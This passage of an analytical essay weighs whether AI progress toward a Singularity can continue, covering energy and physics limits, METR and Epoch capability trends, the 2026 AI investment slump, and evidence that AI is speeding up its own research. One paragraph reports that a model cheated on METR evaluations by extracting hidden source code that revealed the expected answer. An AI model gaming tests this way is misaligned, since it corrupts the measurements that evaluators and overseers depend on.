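His threshold for the Singularity itself is far higher, at a billion times the computing power of all human brains, or 10^35 calculations per second for ten billion brains. At the silicon limit, machines this fast would need about 2 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if each calculation erased only one bit and chips reached Landauer's minimum, the machines would use about 16 times as much power as humanity uses now.

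The known way around Landauer's limit is reversible computing, in which a machine never discards information and can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. Kurzweil discusses it in his 2005 book, and his date for the Singularity depends on it or something similar. Nobody has yet built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary chips. So physics allows decades of further progress in computing but makes the threshold that defines his Singularity very hard to reach by that date.

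### Growth over centuries

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, asked what would happen if energy use kept growing. His blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011) notes that American energy use had grown by 2.9 percent a year since 1650. He chose a slightly lower rate, 2.3 percent, because it multiplies energy use by almost exactly ten every century.

A later summary by UC San Diego starts from humanity's current energy use of 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts. If that use grew by about 2.3% a year, it would exceed the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,300.

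Heat would become a problem earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, the surface would radiate (373/288)^4, or 2.8, times as much as it does at today's average of 288 kelvin. To heat the surface that much, energy use would have to reach almost twice the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, which would happen just after year 400. A cleaner energy source such as nuclear fusion wouldn't help, because it would release heat too.

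A bust hardly changes this calculation, since even a depression that permanently halved energy use would postpone each date by only 30 years. But the assumption of steady growth in energy use has already failed for the United States, where total use has been roughly flat since 2000 while the economy has kept growing. Economic growth can therefore continue for a time without more energy.

In *This Can't Go On*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on energy. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

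Some readers objected that growth can come from better ideas instead of more material. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that better ideas can't sustain 8,200 years of growth. *This Can Go On*, a post that otherwise disagrees with him, accepts that 2 percent growth for that long seems unfeasible. Other readers asked why such a distant limit matters. Karnofsky answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that such a span is short compared with the billions of years that civilisation could last.

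Karnofsky describes three possible futures, in which growth stagnates, collapses after a catastrophe or speeds up sharply before reaching its limits. He considers stagnation less likely than a speed-up. Under his limits, the economy could double every year for up to 250 years, or every month for about 20 years, so a distant limit on growth is compatible with a Singularity this century.

A physical limit that would end 2 percent growth within 8,200 years is compatible with an ordinary century of slow growth. If growth were equally likely to end in each of those years, the chance of it ending in the next 40 would be about half a percent. But a distant limit doesn't guarantee that growth will last until then. Fuel costs stopped airliners from getting faster, and heat stopped processor clock speeds from rising, far below the limits set by the speed of light and Landauer's limit.

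## The present AI trend and its dependence on investment

Most current forecasts of a Singularity extend trends in what AI systems can do, rather than Kurzweil's chart of calculations per dollar. AI companies have kept those trends going by spending far more money every year. In the autumn of 2026 the shares and bonds of many of these companies fell steeply, which may now be a test of whether the technology can advance without a boom. As of early December, it is too soon to see any effect on AI itself.

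### What the forecasts extrapolate

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a common measure of AI capability. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so a steady rise in points becomes exponential growth in capability. This definition is a convention, as with chess ratings, and nobody has shown that a point corresponds to the same amount of useful work at every level.

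The other is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates it from software tasks that people have also done. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Long forecasts are most sensitive to the doubling time. An example in METR's paper starts from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 with a time horizon of 39 minutes. A working month, about 167 hours, is eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1, in autumn 2029. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the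 date would be summer 2027. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the date would be only one doubling later.

The measurements have become less reliable as the models have improved. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its tests included few tasks that take people that long. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can't estimate it precisely.

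Some models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's horizon estimate for such a model depends heavily on how METR detects these attempts and whether it counts them as successes.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

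Companies' records of their own work show weaker AI performance than the tests do. According to OpenAI's figures, which nobody outside the company has checked, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Their 50 percent horizon on ordinary work at OpenAI was therefore still only two or three hours, months after METR's figure for the best models had passed 16 hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

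Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such records and the forecasts is widening. He finds that the horizon at 80 percent reliability on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison somewhat understates the models' progress because staff tend to give the agents harder tasks as they improve, as OpenAI acknowledges. A success rate that doubles in about seven months is fast progress, but it is compatible with a horizon far shorter than the tests suggest.

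### Capital spending, revenue and the fall in share prices

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, by the Financial Times' count. In June 2026 they planned to spend up to $720 billion that year, mostly on AI data centres (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). By the end of October, five large technology companies together planned to spend as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

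These companies paid for the early part of the expansion with their own cash but increasingly rely on investors. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet announced in June that it was raising $80 billion by selling shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in the same way. Earlier busts did the least damage to research that companies paid for out of profits, so this shift makes the boom more fragile.

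Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing gives an unusually detailed picture of an AI developer's finances. The company's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. The half-year figure is probably unaudited, because American rules require audits of only the annual figures in such a filing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in its own valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million.

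Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for seven years of computing at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about 25 times its annualized first-half revenue. He also notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

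OpenAI publishes no audited accounts. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. Axios had reported almost $70 billion in September, so either the two outlets counted different things or one of them is wrong.

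Share prices have fallen and credit conditions have worsened. The Nasdaq Composite peaked on 6 October. After the American midterm elections in November, in which many voters backed limits on data centres, technology shares had their worst fall since the pandemic (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20 percent below its October record, and an index of chip companies was more than 43 percent below its June peak (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026). Chip shares fell steeply again on 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue.

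Lenders have become wary too. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yielded almost 18 percent in late November, a rate that implies serious doubt about repayment. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports record prices for insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing': Is AI euphoria ceasing on Wall Street?* reports a European Central Bank warning that AI companies' debts are hard to trace, partly because the companies own stakes in each other and promise to buy from each other. Telecommunications carriers and internet start-ups depended on one another in a similar way in 2000.

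This is a bust in asset prices, but there is no sign yet of one in investment. Dell, which makes AI servers, raised its annual forecasts for the third time in 2026 while its shares were falling. Investment could still fall later, since British railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did. Politics could also stop construction while money is still available. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

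OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in the summer and autumn of 2026 because of safety concerns, but these were deliberate interruptions rather than busts.

### Computing, algorithms and researchers

AI models improve when developers use more computing for training or find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both trends. The computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although there is little data after 2024. One estimate is that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year, and others range from 3.5-fold to tenfold.

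The two gains multiply, so their logarithms add up:

growth of effective computing = growth of training computing + growth of algorithmic efficiency

If computing grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the logarithmic rates are 1.50 and 1.10, so computing accounts for 58 percent of the progress and algorithms for 42 percent. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, computing's share falls to 40 percent.

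This split understates the role of money, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, in which ideas get harder to find. An extended version counts both experiments and staff as research effort. With the values they use for OpenAI, it gives, in the long run:

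growth of algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of computing for experiments + 0.67 × growth of staff)

OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. If computing for experiments grew as fast as computing for training, about 66 percent of progress came directly from bigger training runs, 21 percent from more experiments and 13 percent from more staff. In that case, nearly nine-tenths of the trend depends on growth in computing. But the equation implies that algorithms improve only 2.2-fold a year, which is less than any of the estimates above for all algorithms together. Something else, such as better training data or help from AI, may explain the difference.

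Spending would have to keep growing very fast to sustain the present AI trend. The four largest investors plan to raise their capital spending by about three-quarters from 2025 to 2026, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs are still growing four- to fivefold a year, they use a larger share of those chips every year, which cannot continue indefinitely.

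### What a halt in spending growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues' main model, which leaves out staff, implies that the time horizon grows in proportion to computing, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of the horizon. If staff are included and keep arriving at the old rate, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family have nearly the same algorithms but used very different amounts of training computing. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing, each tenfold increase made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and they estimated most of the horizons indirectly from other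 tests.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which computing grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If each increase in computing brings a smaller gain than the last, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

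OpenAI was planning for fast growth in that scenario, so a bust could do more harm. If spending stopped growing altogether, chips would still improve. Coyle and Hampton's figures for graphics processors show gains of 21 percent a year in 2015–22 and 39 percent in 2006–15. By the proportional rule, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every four and a half years at the lower rate and about every two and a half years at the higher one.

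If spending stops growing, the effect on Epoch's index depends mostly on algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective computing adds about 15 points. With training computing growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the index would rise 17 points a year, close to OpenAI's 16.4. The table shows the five-year gain with flat spending and chips that improve by 21 percent a year.

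| Assumption | Points from computing | Points from algorithms | Total | Equivalent at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 49 | 36 | 85 | 5 years |
| Spending frozen, algorithms keep their pace | 6 | 36 | 42 | 2.5 years |
| Spending frozen, ideas get harder to find | 6 | 12 | 18 | 1.1 years |
| Spending frozen, algorithms help only as computing grows | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.7 years |

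The third row assumes that research effort stays constant and that each advance makes the next one proportionally harder, so algorithmic efficiency rises 6.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. The fourth row uses the extreme model described earlier, in which capability depends on whichever is scarcer, algorithms or the computing to run them.

A halt in spending growth matters much more than a one-time cut. The computing used to train AI models normally doubles every five and a half months, so if a crash halved spending and the old growth then resumed, progress would fall only five and a half months behind. Each year without spending growth would put it about ten and a half months behind. A three-year halt would be a lasting loss, leaving computing permanently about two and a half years late. Only a permanent slowdown, the case Whitfill and colleagues studied, would be a rate loss.

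### Whether algorithms could carry the trend on

The disagreement about a crash is over which of the last three rows is closest to the truth. People who expect long delays think progress in algorithms would fade without more computing. They point to its faster pace in large models, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold in small ones in a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. After a crash, companies could also afford fewer experiments.

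Cunningham and colleagues also interpret the same finding in the opposite way. Companies expected to have more computing every year, so they had no reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. If computing stopped growing, researchers would look for them, as university laboratories with little money already do. AI would then keep improving, perhaps with a delay while the research changed direction.

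The companies could also enlarge their final training runs somewhat without more computing. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If it used half for final training, those runs would be five times larger, equal to about a year of normal growth. This would delay a slowdown but leave less computing for the search for better algorithms. If a company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell its chips cheaply, as creditors did with fibre after 2001, though chips become obsolete much sooner than cables.

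Revenue could replace some of the lost investment. Anthropic almost covered its operating costs in the first half of 2026, so it could probably keep going at its present size without new investors. But revenue can pay for several times more computing each year only if it grows as fast, and OpenAI's revenue seems to have stalled.

The long-delay view has better evidence for now. The estimates of rapid algorithmic progress all come from years when staff and computing for experiments were growing two- to threefold a year or faster, so they are weak evidence about a period when neither grows. Over four decades, the chip industry also had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep the same pace. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took a middle position, predicting that limits on computing would slow the horizon's growth "somewhat" and that extra investment in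 algorithms would make up part of the difference. In a crash, however, companies would probably have less money for algorithms too.

Whitfill and colleagues note that their forecast could be wrong if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more hardware. Their main model rules this out by assuming that computing limits research.

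### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, who compiled the long series on computing costs, has also looked for signs of acceleration in the whole economy. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines a singularity as a boundary after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth speed up sharply. He thinks the most important question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour.

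The elasticity of substitution measures how easily businesses can replace other inputs with computing. If it is below one, cheaper computing makes the things computers cannot do more valuable, and these end up limiting growth. If it is above one, businesses shift their spending towards computing as it gets cheaper. Capital, which includes computers, then earns a rising share of income, and the economy's growth rate moves closer to that of its fastest-improving part.

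The economist Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*. The number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Under the standard formula, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is then proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^0.2

where 0.2 is 1 − 1/1.25. If capital also grows in quantity by 3 percent a year, effective capital per worker grows by about 13 percent, so the ratio rises by 2.6 percent a year and doubles in 27 years. If capital starts with a third of income, it takes about a century to reach nine-tenths, or somewhat less because growth speeds up along the way. The acceleration is slow, even though innovation never pauses.

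Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two of them. Productivity growth should accelerate as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should approach 100 percent, but workers still receive more than half. Four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. The two that fitted the data implied that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20 percent a year, and Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near.

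He published the final version in 2021, before the present boom, so the tests need repeating with new data. The little new data available so far is consistent with his results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

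The tests may also respond too late to give useful warning. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and at other tasks with easily checked answers while the rest of the economy hardly changes. In that case, Nordhaus's indicators would still look normal well after the acceleration had begun inside a few companies.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

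METR looked for such an acceleration inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the results. On Anthropic's index of test scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates an overall speed-up of about twofold on well-defined tasks, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the change, and attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers this share very uncertain.

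The study is the strongest evidence so far that AI is accelerating its own development, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz accepts the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* but notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a steady acceleration depends on the unreleased models.

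Companies' surveys of their own staff are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these estimates very little weight.

The pace doubled while computing and staff were still growing, so the doubling does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself. In September Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback still too weak for that, but they relied on older surveys, and METR's result may mean that the feedback has since become stronger. To test whether the acceleration can now sustain itself, researchers would need to see what happens when computing and staff stop growing. A bust in AI investment would be a harsh test of this.

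AI researchers also use a lot of computing. According to the iXBT article, by October the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, but the chips that run the agents could otherwise train models or earn revenue. A company short of computing would have to choose among these uses, so research done with agents could shrink as fast as the budget.

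Spending more on AI agents has not replaced human researchers so far. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain. OpenAI's researchers likewise credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. Yet when OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing.

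Investors' expectations are also part of this feedback. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", so that its models improve their successors, and as a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If investors come to doubt that this will work, Anthropic and its competitors will have less money for the chips they need to close the loop, and will be less likely to succeed.
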